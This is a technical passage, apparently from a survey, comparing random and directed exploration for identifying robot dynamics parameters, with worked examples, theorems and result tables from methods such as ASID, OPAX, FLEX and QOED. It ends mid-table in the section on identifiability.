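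A rough calculation shows where the √T comes from. Noise of variance v adds a loss of about v per step, or vT over T steps. The squared error of the estimate falls to about 1/(vT). Acting on the estimate adds a loss per step proportional to that squared error, or about 1/v over T steps. The total, vT + 1/v, is smallest when v = 1/√T, where it equals 2√T. Over 10,000 steps, the best variance is 0.01 and the total loss is about 200, half from the noise and half from the estimation error. The same trade-off applies to directed exploration, so in this problem it can improve only the constants.

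In *High Effort, Low Gain*, Chatzikiriakos, Jamieson and Iannelli (2025) studied how much designed inputs can reduce the data an agent needs to identify a linear system from a finite list of candidates. In their simplest example, a single input drives one state variable, which affects a second. The two candidate systems differ only in the strength of that effect, which is either 0.1 or 0.2. Every way of using the same input energy is equally informative, so random inputs are already optimal.

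When one input drives an unknown part of the system and d other inputs drive parts the agent already understands, random exploration spreads its energy evenly, so only 1/(d + 1) of it goes to the input that matters. The best design puts all of it there. If the information comes mainly from the inputs rather than from the noise, a robot with one uncertain motor and nine familiar ones may need about ten times as much data under random exploration as under the best design. This loss grows in proportion to the number of inputs, whereas the loss in the threshold example grows exponentially.

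Simulations showed the same pattern. When four candidate systems differed in only a few entries, random inputs identified the true system much more slowly than designed ones. The gap was much smaller with 20 alternatives scattered at random around the true system, because the uncertainty was no longer concentrated in particular directions that designed inputs could target.

### Features that cannot be zero on a whole region

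Most robots are not linear. Musavi and colleagues consider systems of the form

next x = θφ(x, u) + noise,

where θ holds the unknown parameters and φ is a known list of possibly nonlinear features. The threshold example has this form too, so random exploration cannot work for all such systems. What goes wrong there is that the feature multiplied by A₂ is exactly zero whenever the state is shorter than 3/2.

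Their theorem excludes this by requiring every feature to be real-analytic, meaning that near any point it equals a convergent power series. Polynomials, sines, cosines and exponentials all qualify. A real-analytic function that is zero throughout some region, however small, is zero everywhere, so such a feature cannot be zero throughout the area around the starting point and nonzero further away.

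The theorem also requires the features to be linearly independent, meaning no feature is a linear combination of the others. The noise and the random inputs must be bounded, independent from step to step, and not confined to a few special values. The system must also be locally stable, meaning the state stays within a bounded range when disturbances are bounded.

The proof takes an arbitrary combination of the features. Because the features are independent and analytic, the combination is analytic and not zero everywhere, so the points where it vanishes have no volume. Random noise spread over a range has a positive chance of landing elsewhere, so the combination has a positive mean square after the next step. Stability and bounded noise keep the states within a closed, bounded set, where the mean square has a positive minimum. A standard probability inequality then gives positive constants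 s and p such that, whatever has happened so far and whichever combination is chosen, its size at the next step is at least s with probability at least p. This is a probabilistic form of persistent excitation.

With that established, a general result of Simchowitz and co-authors limits the least-squares error. Leaving out some logarithmic factors, and once T is large enough, the error is at most about

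(90σ / (p × s)) × √((n + k) / T),

where σ is the scale of the noise, n the number of state variables and k the number of features. The error therefore falls as 1/√T, as it does in linear systems. The result also covers a robot that follows a smooth (analytic) control policy and adds random noise to its actions, so it can gather data while it works.

Musavi and colleagues tested the rate in simulation on a pendulum and a quadrotor, a drone with four propellers. The pendulum had two unknown parameters, which depend on its mass and length. The quadrotor had 13 state variables and seven unknown parameters. Both ran a simple controller with random noise added, and in both the error, averaged over 20 runs, fell as 1/√T. The theoretical bound was higher than the actual error by a constant factor.

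An extended version, *Finite Sample Identification of Analytic Nonlinear Systems* (Musavi, Guo and colleagues, 2026), shows what happens without some of these premises. One counterexample has the feature sin(u) and a random input that is always either π or −π. The sine is zero at both values, so its parameter stays unknown however long the robot runs. Two-valued random signals are common in system identification, so this could happen in practice. Drawing the input from a continuous range solves the problem.

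Another counterexample uses a feature that is smooth but not analytic. The feature is exactly zero until the state exceeds 4, then rises so gently that all its derivatives exist. Because the inputs lie between −2 and 2 and the noise between −1 and 1, the state never exceeds 3, and the parameter never affects the data. Smoothness alone is therefore not enough for random exploration to identify the parameter. Directed exploration would fail too unless the agent were allowed larger inputs, because no sequence of inputs between −2 and 2 can push the state past 4.

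The comparison is fairer in a version with unbounded Gaussian noise, where the feature is zero unless the length of an n-dimensional state exceeds n. The random input and noise together usually have a length of about √(2n), so the probability of reaching the informative region at any step falls exponentially with n. A directed agent with the same average energy could apply no input for n steps and then a single input of length about n, which would often be enough to reach the region.

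### Information that is never zero can still be tiny

The theorem guarantees that s and p are above zero but gives no minimum size for either. Since the error is proportional to 1/(p × s × √T), the number of steps needed for a given precision is proportional to 1/(p² × s²). If s is a thousand times smaller, the robot needs a million times as much data.

In a smooth version of the test strip, grip shifts the robot's motion at position x by θ times the feature exp(−(x − 10)²/2), a bell-shaped curve centred on the strip. The feature is analytic and never zero, so every cell in the corridor provides some information about θ. But the Fisher information of a step is proportional to the square of the feature, so it falls as exp(−d²), where d is the distance from the strip's centre.

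| Distance from the centre of the strip | Steps needed to match one step at the centre |
|---|---|
| 0 cells | 1 |
| 1 cell | 2.7 |
| 3 cells | 8,100 |
| 5 cells | 72 billion |
| 10 cells | about 3 × 10⁴³ |

If a controller holds the robot within five cells of its starting point, the error still falls as 1/√T, consistent with the theorem, but an accurate estimate would take far too long. In practice, the smooth strip is as undetectable from cell 0 as the original one.

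The threshold example can be changed in the same way, by replacing the abrupt switch in A₂'s influence at a squared length of 9/4 with the analytic curve 1/(1 + exp(−20(‖x‖² − 9/4))), where ‖x‖ is the length of the state. At the typical squared length of 4/3, the curve is about 10⁻⁸, so a typical step provides about 10⁻¹⁶ times as much information as one beyond the threshold. With a little bounded noise and a stable A₂, the system meets the theorem's conditions, yet in high dimensions random exploration is about as hopeless as before.

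How s and p depend on the number of dimensions is mostly unknown. Both papers by Musavi and colleagues leave explicit formulas to future work, and the later one also leaves open how much data is needed for analytic systems under Gaussian noise. They note that other researchers have shown the constants to be independent of dimension for bilinear systems, where the only nonlinearity is the product of state and input.

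Even bilinear systems require a lot of data to identify when the agent cannot see the whole state. *Finite Sample Identification of Partially Observed Bilinear Dynamical Systems* (2025) proves that random inputs still give persistent excitation there, but the guarantee includes a factor of (p + 1)^(L+1), where p is now the number of inputs and L is the number of past steps the estimator uses. With three inputs and five past steps, this factor is 4,096. A better choice of inputs would not remove it, because it is the dimension of the vectors the estimator works from.

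*One-shot identification of analytic systems* (2026) shows that the coefficients of an analytic system can be recovered using any input that is continuous but nowhere differentiable, such as the Weierstrass function, which has no slope at any point. In a precise mathematical sense, nearly all continuous functions are like this. The result explains why rough, irregular inputs are a safe choice, but it concerns recovery in principle and does not address how faint the signal may be.

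Before relying on random exploration, a designer can check in simulation whether the data would reveal some combination of the features only faintly. Musavi and colleagues estimated the constants in their bound numerically to compare it with the actual errors. They fixed a value s, simulated 20 trajectories, drew 1,000 random combinations of the features, and recorded the lowest probability with which any combination exceeded s at the next step. This calculation uses the true parameters, which a robot does not have, but a designer could repeat it for a range of plausible values. The result will tend to be optimistic, because 1,000 random combinations may miss the one that the data reveal least.

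### How much directed exploration saves when random exploration works

Random exploration works on the pendulum, so comparing methods there measures how much directed exploration adds. Musavi and colleagues (2026) counted the samples that different methods needed to reduce the error to 10⁻⁴, averaged over five runs.

| Inputs | Estimator | Samples needed | Computing time (s) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random | Least squares | 160,000 | 11.7 |
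| Directed | Least squares | 41,000 | 20.1 |
| Random | Set membership, fast version | 4,500 | 17.2 |
| Random | Set membership, full version | 3,500 | 187.2 |

Directed exploration, here the method of Mania and colleagues, needed about a quarter as many samples as random exploration. The simulation samples the pendulum every 0.01 seconds, so on a real pendulum the method would cut data collection from about 27 minutes to 7 while adding only a few seconds of computation.

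Switching to set-membership estimation reduced the number of samples needed even further. This method uses a known limit on the noise and discards every parameter value that would require larger noise to explain the data. For common types of bounded noise, its error falls roughly as 1/T instead of 1/√T. With random inputs, it needed 1/45 to 1/35 as many samples as least squares. The comparison is slightly uneven because the set-membership runs stopped when the range of remaining values was narrow enough, while the others stopped when the actual error was small enough. If the assumed noise limit is too low, a single disturbance above it could rule out the true value.

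Xie and Bemporad (2025), in *Online design of experiments by active learning for nonlinear system identification*, compared random and directed inputs on three simulated industrial systems: two connected water tanks, an ethylene oxidation plant, and a robot arm. They fitted neural networks rather than physical parameters. Their directed method chose inputs that led to uncertain predictions or little-visited states. The table gives R², the percentage of the variation in new data that the fitted model explained, for tests without output limits.

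| System | Type of network | Random inputs | Directed inputs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Water tanks | Feedforward | 97.92 | 98.17 |
| Water tanks | Recurrent | 96.67 | 97.24 |
| Ethylene plant | Feedforward | 92.57 | 92.96 |
| Ethylene plant | Recurrent | 92.22 | 92.78 |
| Robot arm | Feedforward | 98.16 | 98.62 |
| Robot arm | Recurrent | 92.04 | 95.79 |

Most of the gains are below one percentage point. The exception is the recurrent network for the robot arm, where directed inputs reduced the unexplained variation from 8.0% to 4.2%.

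Not every directed method beat random inputs. One method, which sought points far from earlier data in both inputs and predicted outputs, did worse than random on the robot arm, scoring 94.74 with the feedforward network and 89.06 with the recurrent one. Another, which chose the input on which several models disagreed most, did so poorly that Xie and Bemporad left it out of their results. A simple rule that only looked for unvisited states, without using the model's uncertainty, came close to the best method in several tests.

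These figures may understate the value of directed exploration. Xie and Bemporad tested the models on data produced by random inputs, at least for the water tanks and the ethylene plant. Random inputs rarely reach some states, so a model that had also learned about those states would score little better. A test on a task that took the system into them could give a different ranking.

Random inputs are also faster to compute. On the water tanks, choosing a random input took 0.04 milliseconds on average, while the best directed method took 91 milliseconds. Both are fast enough for the tanks, which need a new input every half second, but the directed method is too slow for the robot arm, which needs one every half millisecond. For such fast systems, Xie and Bemporad suggest running the directed method on a simulated copy in advance and replaying the inputs on the real machine. This works only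 to the extent that the copy resembles the machine being identified.

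## How directed exploration is planned before the parameter is known

The most informative actions often depend on the parameter the robot does not know yet. Suppose the rough patch in the sliding example is 1 metre long and the robot can push the object onto it only once. The speed readings give information about μ only while the object is sliding on the patch, so the robot should make the slide last as long as possible. The object stops early if the push is too gentle and slides off the far end if it is too hard. The best push makes it stop exactly at the far end. This takes a launch speed of √(2 × μ × g × 1 m), which the robot can calculate only if it already knows μ.

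The table shows how long the slide lasts when the robot plans its push for one value of μ but the real value may be different. Each second of sliding gives ten readings, which together provide about 960 units of Fisher information.

| Push planned for | Launch speed (m/s) | Sliding time if μ is 0.2 | Sliding time if μ is 0.3 | Sliding time if μ is 0.4 | Lowest possible variance of the estimate, averaged over the three cases |
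|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| μ = 0.2 | 1.98 | 1.01 s | 0.67 s | 0.51 s | 0.00155 |
| μ = 0.3 | 2.42 | 0.52 s | 0.82 s | 0.62 s | 0.00165 |
| μ = 0.4 | 2.80 | 0.42 s | 0.48 s | 0.71 s | 0.00204 |

If the robot plans for 0.4 and μ is actually 0.2, it gets less than half the information it could have. In other problems, the parameter also determines whether the robot can reach the informative region. For example, a robot that does not know how well its wheels grip may not know whether it can climb the ramp to the test strip.

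### Averaging over a prior in simulation

One solution is to choose the push that works best on average. If the three values of μ are equally likely, this is the push at 1.98 m/s. In the worst case, when μ is 0.4, it gives 71% of the information that the best push for that value would give.

Memmel and colleagues apply this idea to robot arms in their method, ASID (Active Exploration for System Identification). It looks for the exploration policy π that minimises

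average over θ of trace( I(θ, π)⁻¹ ),

where I(θ, π) is the Fisher information matrix of the trajectories that π produces when the parameters have the value θ. The average runs over a prior distribution of θ.

ASID starts from a simulator whose parameter values may be wrong. It varies these values at random while using proximal policy optimisation, a standard reinforcement-learning algorithm, to train an exploration policy that produces informative trajectories. The robot then runs this policy in the real world for one episode. To fit the parameters, ASID replays the robot's actions in the simulator with many candidate values, keeps the candidates whose trajectories come closest to the real one, draws new candidates near those, and repeats. Finally, it trains a task policy in the corrected simulator, and the robot runs that policy without further training. The method assumes that the simulator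 would match the real world with the right parameter values.

The exploration policy is trained in the same inaccurate simulator that would have produced a bad task policy, but it can still work because exploring usually requires less precision. Memmel and colleagues give the example of a robot arm that has to hit a ball of unknown mass to a target. The right force depends on the mass, so a policy trained with the wrong mass will almost certainly miss, but nearly any hit is enough to learn the mass.

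The same is true of the sliding object. Suppose it must stop 0.5 m along the patch. A push planned for μ = 0.3 sends it 0.75 m if μ is really 0.2 and 0.375 m if μ is 0.4, both far from the target. The exploratory push at 1.98 m/s gives at least five useful readings whether μ is 0.2, 0.3 or 0.4.

An exploration policy may work for parameter values outside its training range. Until the arm touches the ball, the robot has no evidence about friction, so the policy approaches the ball the same way whatever the friction is. Memmel and colleagues found that their policy still pushed the ball successfully at unfamiliar friction values. It also handled new starting positions within the arm's reach.

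### ASID in simulation and on a real robot

In the simulated test with three surfaces, the ball started on the leftmost one, so the arm had to knock it onto the other two to learn their friction. ASID's policy did so, but a 2019 method by Kumar and co-authors mostly left the ball on the surface where it started. That method trains a neural network to infer the parameters from a trajectory and rewards exploration that reduces the network's errors.

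Another test had four balls, only one of which had unknown friction. ASID's policy targeted that ball. Model-Based Active Exploration (MAX), which seeks out states where several learned models disagree, also spent time on the other three because moving them produced new states. That time was wasted in this test, though the behavior is reasonable for an agent meant to learn everything about its surroundings.

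Memmel and colleagues then measured how useful each method's data was for two later tasks. In one, the arm had to place a rod with an uneven mass distribution on a ledge so that it balanced, and the error was the rod's tilt angle. In the other, the arm had to hit a golf ball to a target over a surface of unknown friction.

| Method | Rod tilt, mass on the left (degrees) | Rod tilt, mass in the middle | Rod tilt, mass on the right | Ball reached target |
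|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random exploration | 12.4 | 4.2 | 15.3 | 10.6% |
| Kumar and co-authors | 13.7 | 2.8 | 15.3 | 9.5% |
| Domain randomisation | 26.7 | 13.1 | 1.1 | 8.75% |
| ASID's exploration with a learned estimator | 17.7 | 4.7 | 10.0 | 11.0% |
| Full ASID | 0.0 | 0.7 | 0.0 | 28.0% |

With full ASID, the ball reached the target nearly three times as often as with random exploration, although it still missed 72% of the time. The method in the fourth row used ASID's exploration but replaced the search over simulated trajectories with a neural network like that of Kumar and co-authors. It did hardly better than random exploration, because the network performed poorly on trajectories unlike those in its training. Directed exploration therefore helped only when combined with a good method of fitting the parameters.

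Domain randomisation, which trains one task policy over many parameter values and collects no real data, is the main alternative to identification. In the rod task, its policy always gripped the rod at the same point. This worked well for rods with their mass on the right, which tilted only 1.1 degrees, but badly for the others. One policy can fail because different parameter values may need different actions. In the sliding example, if the object must stop within 5 cm of the 0.5 m mark, no single launch speed works for more than one of the three values of μ. ASID does use domain randomisation to train its exploration policy, where one behaviour can work for every value.

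Both tasks in the table consist of a single action, so the robot cannot correct a mistake. This favours identification. In a longer task, a policy trained by domain randomisation can often respond to errors as they appear, so a wrong friction estimate may matter less.

On a real robot arm, ASID balanced the rod in 6 of 9 attempts, and domain randomisation in none. ASID succeeded in only 1 of 3 attempts when the mass was near the middle, where the data left the parameters ambiguous. In a small shuffleboard game, where the arm had to shoot a puck into a target zone on a waxed board, ASID succeeded in 7 of 10 attempts and domain randomisation in 3.

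These samples are small. If the two methods were equally good, chance would produce a gap in ASID's favour at least as large as the one in the rod task about 0.5% of the time. For shuffleboard the figure is about 9%, so that result is only suggestive. The real-robot trials show that collecting data and correcting the simulator beats collecting none. They did not include random exploration, so they do not show how much of the gain came from choosing the data well.

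### Starting from a first estimate

A robot can make a rough estimate from ordinary data and plan its exploration around that, instead of averaging over a wide prior. Sobanbabu and colleagues did this with legged robots in 2025. They first recorded a robot performing hand-designed movements or following existing walking policies, and fitted its mass properties and motor strength to the recordings. They then calculated which further movements would be most informative if these estimates were correct, had the robot perform them, and fitted the parameters again.

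A policy trained from scratch to maximise Fisher information can make a legged robot move erratically, so Sobanbabu and colleagues kept an existing walking policy and optimised only the commands it received, such as speed and gait type. The resulting commands made the robot move faster and use more demanding gaits, including pronking, in which all four feet leave the ground together.

The table gives tracking errors on real robots, relative to a policy trained with the manufacturer's parameter values and a normal amount of domain randomisation. The four-legged robot carried a load of about a third of its weight.

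| Task | Wider domain randomisation | First estimate | After directed exploration |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forward jump | 1.75 | 0.60 | 0.48 |
| Turning jump | 1.40 | 0.64 | 0.37 |
| Following speed commands | 1.06 | 0.80 | 0.58 |
| Following tilt commands | 0.85 | 0.96 | 0.73 |
| Humanoid following speed commands | 1.10 | 0.87 | not tested |

Training over a wider range of parameters made both jumps much worse, because a policy that must work for every robot in that range becomes too cautious for the actual one. For the tilt commands, the first estimate hardly helped. Sobanbabu and colleagues suspect that the hand-designed movements did not excite the parameters that matter for tilting. Directed exploration reduced the tilt error to 0.73.

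Directed exploration accounts for only part of the improvement in the last column, because the robot had also collected more data by then. For the forward jump, Sobanbabu and colleagues ran a fairer comparison in which the second round of data came from random commands. Directed commands still gave the smallest error, 3.6 cm on a jump of 85 cm. They did not try the second round on the humanoid, which is harder to explore with safely because it has many joints and can fall.

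A plan made from a single estimate can miss more than half of the available information, as the first table in this section shows for a first estimate of 0.4 and a true value of 0.2. The robot can reduce this loss by repeating the cycle, as the methods below do.

Many roboticists still don't use directed exploration. For *AdaDexTrack* (2026), a system for controlling robot hands, researchers moved the joints in sine waves of several frequencies and amplitudes, and fitted the joints' stiffness and damping to the recordings. They then trained the controller with small random variations in the robot's parameters and large ones in the objects' mass, friction and bounciness. This makes sense when one robot will handle many objects, because the robot's parameters need to be measured only once, but each new object would need its own experiment.

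*TAM* (2026) questions whether to fit parameters at all, as ASID does. Fitting works poorly when a short list of named quantities cannot describe the difference between the simulator and the robot, and several settings can often explain the same motion. TAM's neural network instead turns the recent motion into an internal summary and uses it to correct the motor commands, without estimating a mass or a friction coefficient. The summary still cannot contain information that the recent motion did not reveal.

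### Planning, tracking and re-estimating

Mania and colleagues repeat the cycle of estimating and exploring, and prove how fast the error shrinks. Their method applies to systems with known features φ and an unknown parameter matrix A, where next x = Aφ(x, u) + noise. Each round has four steps:

1. Fit A to all the data so far by least squares, and find the direction in feature space that the data cover least.
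2. Using the fitted model and ignoring noise, plan a sequence of at most H inputs that leads to a state whose features point strongly in that direction, or to one whose features are poorly known.
3. Follow the plan. After each step, observe the real state and choose the input that should bring the next state closest to the planned one. If some input would give a measurement of poorly known features immediately, take it and end the plan early.
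4. Add the new data and start again.

A feature vector φ is poorly known when φᵀM⁻¹φ is large, where M is the sum of φφᵀ over all past data. With a single feature that the agent has measured n times at the same strength, φᵀM⁻¹φ equals 1/n.

The agent plans with a model that may be wrong, so it may not end up where it intended. The proof shows that every plan still produces at least one useful measurement. If all the features the agent meets along the way are well known, the model predicts them accurately, and the agent gets close enough to its goal to make a useful measurement there. If it goes astray, it must have met poorly known features, and measuring those is also informative.

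The resulting error is at most about

(size of the noise / controllability) × √(dimension × H / T),

where T is the number of steps and controllability measures how strongly the agent can excite the direction that is hardest to excite. Because the proof counts on only one useful measurement per plan, 10,000 steps with plans of 20 steps count as about 500 measurements. Apart from this and the controllability term, the error falls as 1/√T, as in ordinary regression.

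The guarantee requires features that change smoothly and noise small enough for the agent to follow its plans. The smoothness condition excludes the abrupt threshold example that Mania and colleagues use to motivate the method, but the guarantee does cover similar systems that have been smoothed. The method also needs a solver for the planning problem, which is intractable in general, though engineers often solve such problems in practice.

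The condition on the initial data is the most restrictive. Before making its first plan, the agent must have data that cover every feature direction to some extent. In the threshold example, the agent must therefore have been beyond the threshold, and because that example has no noise, those data would determine A₂ exactly before the method started. The theorem thus describes how an agent improves a rough estimate of all the dynamics parameters, but does not guarantee that it will find an informative region it has never visited.

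### Planning optimistically

An agent that plans using only its current best estimate may fail to explore. Suppose the test strip lies 1 metre up a ramp, and the robot estimates from a few attempts on gentler slopes that it can climb 0.9 m, with a standard deviation of 0.2 m. It predicts from the 0.9 m estimate that it cannot reach the strip, so it stays at the bottom and collects no data that could correct the estimate.

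Sukhija and colleagues avoid this by planning as if the dynamics were as favourable as the data allow. If the robot treats anything within two standard deviations of its estimate as possible, it may be able to climb 1.3 m, so it tries. If it reaches the strip, it can measure the grip. If it stops at 0.9 m, its uncertainty falls, perhaps to 0.04 m. The highest climb it still considers possible is then 0.98 m, so it stops trying.

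Their method, OPAX (Optimistic Active Exploration), uses a statistical model that gives both a prediction and an uncertainty for every state and action. The planner imagines the next state as

next x = prediction + β × uncertainty × η + noise,

where β sets how many standard deviations count as plausible. For each state variable, η is a number between −1 and 1 that the planner may choose freely, as if it were an extra control. It chooses actions and values of η together to maximise the sum of information gains over one episode. The robot then carries out only the actions, updates the model with the new data and plans the next episode.

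The real trajectory usually differs from the imagined one, but the difference at each step is at most proportional to the model's uncertainty about the states and actions the robot encounters. If an episode goes worse than the model predicted, the robot has therefore visited states and actions where the model was uncertain and collected useful data there, much as in the proof of Mania and colleagues.

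Gaussian process models are a common way to represent an unknown function together with its uncertainty. For these models, Sukhija and colleagues prove that the remaining variance falls roughly as 1/√N over N episodes at every state and action that some allowed policy can reach. The bound grows with episode length, and can grow exponentially if the noise is not Gaussian. The proof assumes that the model's uncertainty estimates are reliable, meaning that the true dynamics lie within the plausible range used for planning.

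In simulation, directed exploration clearly beat random exploration, but the evidence that optimism itself helps is weaker. Sukhija and colleagues compared OPAX with a planner that uses the model's average prediction and one that samples plausible predictions at random. On a pendulum, all three reduced the uncertainty about equally well with a Gaussian process model, and OPAX did slightly better with neural networks. The three performed similarly on most later tasks. Random exploration never produced a model good enough to solve the mountain-car task, in which a weak car has to swing back and forth to get out of a valley. In a 58-dimensional task with a robot arm and four blocks, OPAX did about as well as the best existing method.

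Sukhija and colleagues also compared OPAX with a learner that explored only to solve one task, and so learned little about the rest of its environment. OPAX matched this learner on the tasks the learner had trained for and did much better on three new ones.

### Re-planning at every step

A robot that plans a whole episode in advance cannot use what it learns until the episode is over, and it has to solve a large optimisation problem each time. *FLEX* (Blanke and Lelarge, 2023) instead chooses each input only for the information that the next state will provide.

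At every step, FLEX updates the parameter estimate and the matrix M, then looks for the input that most increases the determinant of M one step ahead. The time between steps is short, so the state can change only a little, and a linear approximation of the features is accurate enough. This turns the choice into a small quadratic problem in the input u:

maximise uᵀQu − 2bᵀu, with the length of u limited.

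The current model and M determine Q and b. For a robot with two motors, Q is a 2 × 2 matrix, however many parameters the model has. Most of the computation goes into the derivatives needed for Q and b, and this computation grows with the size of the model.

Blanke and Lelarge counted how many observations each method needed before a controller could use the learned model to swing up a pendulum or a pole on a cart.

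| Method | Pendulum: observations | Pendulum: relative computing time | Cart and pole: observations | Cart and pole: relative computing time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random inputs | over 2,000 | 1 | over 2,000 | 1 |
| MAX | 2,000 | 100 | over 2,000 | 20 |
| Receding-horizon curiosity | 500 | 8 | 600 | 2 |
| FLEX | 50 | 4 | 300 | 1.6 |

Receding-horizon curiosity plans informative inputs several steps ahead, but it needed ten times as many observations as FLEX on the pendulum. Blanke and Lelarge took the figures for the competing methods from an earlier paper that used different controllers, and they chose the success threshold themselves. They advise comparing only orders of magnitude, so the pendulum result is strong, but the twofold difference on the cart and pole means little.

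Re-planning at every step helps most when the parameters change. In another simulation, a spaceship had to learn the position of a star that moved in a circle and repelled anything close to it. A planner that looked 50 steps ahead tracked the star at first but then lost it, because its plans went out of date before it finished carrying them out. FLEX kept track of the star and used about one-hundredth of the computing time.

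### Why looking one step ahead can fail

FLEX works because in these systems the available information usually changes gradually from one state to the next, so an agent that plans only a short way ahead can move towards states that offer more of it. In the corridor with the test strip, every action before the strip has an expected information gain of 0 bits, so an agent that looks one step ahead for information rates them all equally. If it always breaks ties in favour of pushing, it stays at cell 0 forever. If it breaks them at random, it wanders until it happens to reach the strip, which usually takes far longer than walking straight there.

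Planning 10 steps ahead does not help either, because the robot needs 10 steps to reach the strip and an 11th to push.

| Steps planned ahead | Best expected information gain (bits) |
|---|---|
| 1 to 10 | 0 |
| 11 | 0.53 |
| 12 | 0.74 |
| 13 | 0.86 |

With three actions per cell, there are 3¹¹ = 177,147 sequences of 11 actions. A computer can check them all for the corridor, but the number triples with each extra step. Methods like ASID instead train a policy in simulation. The policy tries actions at random, reaches the strip by chance, and gradually learns that the cells leading to it are worth entering. It still finds the strip through random exploration, but a few thousand wasted steps matter little in a simulator.

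The smooth version of the strip is easier for a short-sighted agent. The information rises very slightly with every cell, so an agent using a one-step rule that always moves in the better direction would go straight to the strip. But if the agent also had to learn another parameter that was easier to measure near cell 0, the larger gain from staying would outweigh the tiny gain from stepping towards the strip.

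A one-step rule can also fail by acting too soon. Loxley and Sommer (2025), in *Learning controllable dynamics through informative exploration*, show this in a world with two states. In state 1, action 1 moves the agent permanently to state 2, and action 2 leaves it in state 1. The agent does not know this and has 20 steps to learn what each action does in each state. For every action, it calculates the predicted information gain, which is how much it expects one more observation to change its estimate of where that action leads.

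The greedy agent, which always takes the action with the highest immediate gain, chose action 1 on its first step. It spent the remaining 19 steps in state 2 and never learned what action 2 does in state 1. Random exploration did better, because it stayed in state 1 slightly longer on average. The best embodied explorer used rollout. Before each choice, it simulated taking each action once and then behaving greedily until the end, and it picked the action with the highest total gain. It tried action 2 six times before leaving state 1.

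The difference mattered in a later task with 100 states. In state 1, action 1 had a cost of 2 and action 2 had a cost of 1. All other costs were 0. The best policy is to take action 1 once and leave state 1, for a total cost of 2. An agent that has hardly tried action 2 in state 1 still estimates that it probably leads to another state, so it chooses action 2 for its lower cost. It then never leaves state 1 and incurs a cost of 1 on every step, which adds up to 100 with a discount factor of 0.99. With Loxley and Sommer's prior, an agent needs six trials of action 2 before it stops making this mistake. The rollout agent had made exactly six, and its total cost was 2. The greedy and random agents each had a total cost of 100.

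One caveat to this result is that the rollout agent simulated futures with the same program that generated the real environment, so it could test the consequences of an action without taking it. A robot in an unfamiliar building has no such program and would have to simulate from its own belief, which may be wrong about places it has not yet explored.

Rollout also has trouble finding places that the policy it simulates rarely or never reaches. In the corridor, if the greedy policy always pushes when there is a tie, every simulated future stays in the first few cells and yields nothing, so rollout doesn't favor moving toward the strip either. If the policy breaks ties at random, some simulated futures do reach the strip. Futures that begin with a step to the right reach it slightly more often, but detecting the difference may take a great many simulations.

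A follow-up, *An Optimal Policy for Learning Controllable Dynamics by Exploration* (Loxley, 2025), keeps the greedy rule but temporarily forbids some actions. Until a certain time, the agent may not enter a state that would limit its later choices, such as a trap in a maze, and it takes the most informative of the remaining actions. In the two-state world, searching over all such rules showed that the agent should avoid action 1 in state 1 until the seventh step, which gives the same six trials of action 2 as rollout. The rule takes little computation to follow, but finding it still requires simulating the environment many times. It also would not help in the corridor, where no action looks worth taking to the robot.

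## Which parameters can be learned and which are worth learning

A robot can visit an informative region and still not learn a parameter, because another unknown parameter may affect the motion in the same way. It can also learn a parameter that doesn't affect its later task. A robot with limited time therefore has to consider both whether it can learn a parameter from its data and whether the task depends on it.

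### Parameters with the same effect

Suppose the robot pushes a box across a floor with a constant force of 10 newtons. As before, it reads the speed every 0.1 seconds, with noise of 0.1 m/s. It knows neither the mass of the box nor its friction coefficient μ. The equation is simpler in terms of w, which is 1 divided by the mass:

next v = v + 0.1 × (10w − 9.8μ) + noise.

A box of 2 kg with μ = 0.3 accelerates at 10 × 0.5 − 9.8 × 0.3 = 2.06 m/s², and so does a box of 1.67 kg with μ = 0.4. Any given speed reading is equally likely from either box, so the robot cannot tell them apart however long it pushes. A parameter is identifiable if the available data could determine its value. In this experiment the acceleration is identifiable, but the mass and the friction are not.

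The Fisher information matrix shows the problem in numbers. Raising w by 1 raises the next speed by 1 m/s, and raising μ by 1 lowers it by 0.98 m/s. Multiplying these sensitivities together and dividing by the noise variance gives the information from one step:

| | w | μ |
|---|---|---|
| **w** | 100 | −98 |
| **μ** | −98 | 96.04 |

The determinant is 100 × 96.04 − 98² = 0, so one eigenvalue is 0 and the other is about 196. The two boxes differ along the direction with the zero eigenvalue, in which w rises by 0.98 for every rise of 1 in μ. Taking a thousand times as many steps would multiply every entry by a thousand and leave the zero eigenvalue at zero.

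The diagonal entry for μ is misleading here. It is 96, the same as for the freely sliding object, whose friction a robot can measure easily, but the push would provide that much information about friction only if the robot already knew the box's mass. Whether a parameter is identifiable depends on what else the robot does not know.

The robot can identify both parameters if it also stops pushing for a step and lets the box slide, because the mass then drops out of the equation and the readings depend only on friction. One pushing step and one sliding step together give eigenvalues of 254 and 38. Changing the force slightly helps much less. With one step at 10 N and one at 11 N, the smaller eigenvalue is only 0.23, so the robot would need about 160 times as many steps to estimate the least certain combination of mass and friction equally well.

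On real robots, too, different parameter settings can produce the same motion. Yu and colleagues mention a four-legged robot on ice, whose odd movements could come from the ground or from worn motors. Another case is the rod that ASID's robot arm struggled to balance when the rod's centre of mass was near the middle. If several parameter settings explained the recorded motion equally well, repeating the same movements would not have helped distinguish them, but a different movement might have.

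### Choosing the parameters that the data can reveal

Checking for such overlaps by hand is impractical when a robot has many parameters. The simulated humanoid that Yu and colleagues use has 119. Their method, QOED (Quasi-Optimal Experimental Design), uses the information matrix to decide which parameters to pursue. It has four steps:

1. **Estimate the parameters.** The information matrix depends on their values, so QOED first fits them to the recorded motion by the same replay method as ASID.
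2. **Find the well-observed directions.** It computes the eigenvalues of the information matrix and keeps the directions whose eigenvalues are at least 0.1 and at least 1% of the largest one.
3. **Choose a compact set of parameters.** A well-observed direction usually mixes several physical parameters. QOED picks no more parameters than there are well-observed directions, and looks for a set that covers those directions well. It rejects a parameter if its effects on them are nearly proportional to those of one it has already picked.
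4. **Correct for the other parameters.** QOED rewards exploration only for information about the chosen parameters that the remaining ones could not account for.

Yu and colleagues call the parameters chosen for the robot to learn critical parameters, and the others nuisance parameters. Nuisance parameters still affect the data.

For the pushed box, QOED keeps only the direction with eigenvalue 196, so it can choose only one parameter. It chooses w because w contributes slightly more to that direction than the friction μ does, and it treats μ as the nuisance parameter.

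For the correction, let K be the part of the information matrix that concerns the critical parameters, N the part that concerns the nuisance parameters, and C the entries that link the two. The corrected information is

K − C N⁻¹ Cᵀ,

and QOED's objective is its trace. For one push of the box this gives 100 − 98² / 96.04 = 0, because a change in friction could explain everything that the push seems to reveal about mass. The table compares three objectives on two short plans.

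| Plan | All parameters (plain trace) | Only w, uncorrected | Only w, corrected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Push with 10 N twice | 392 | 200 | 0 |
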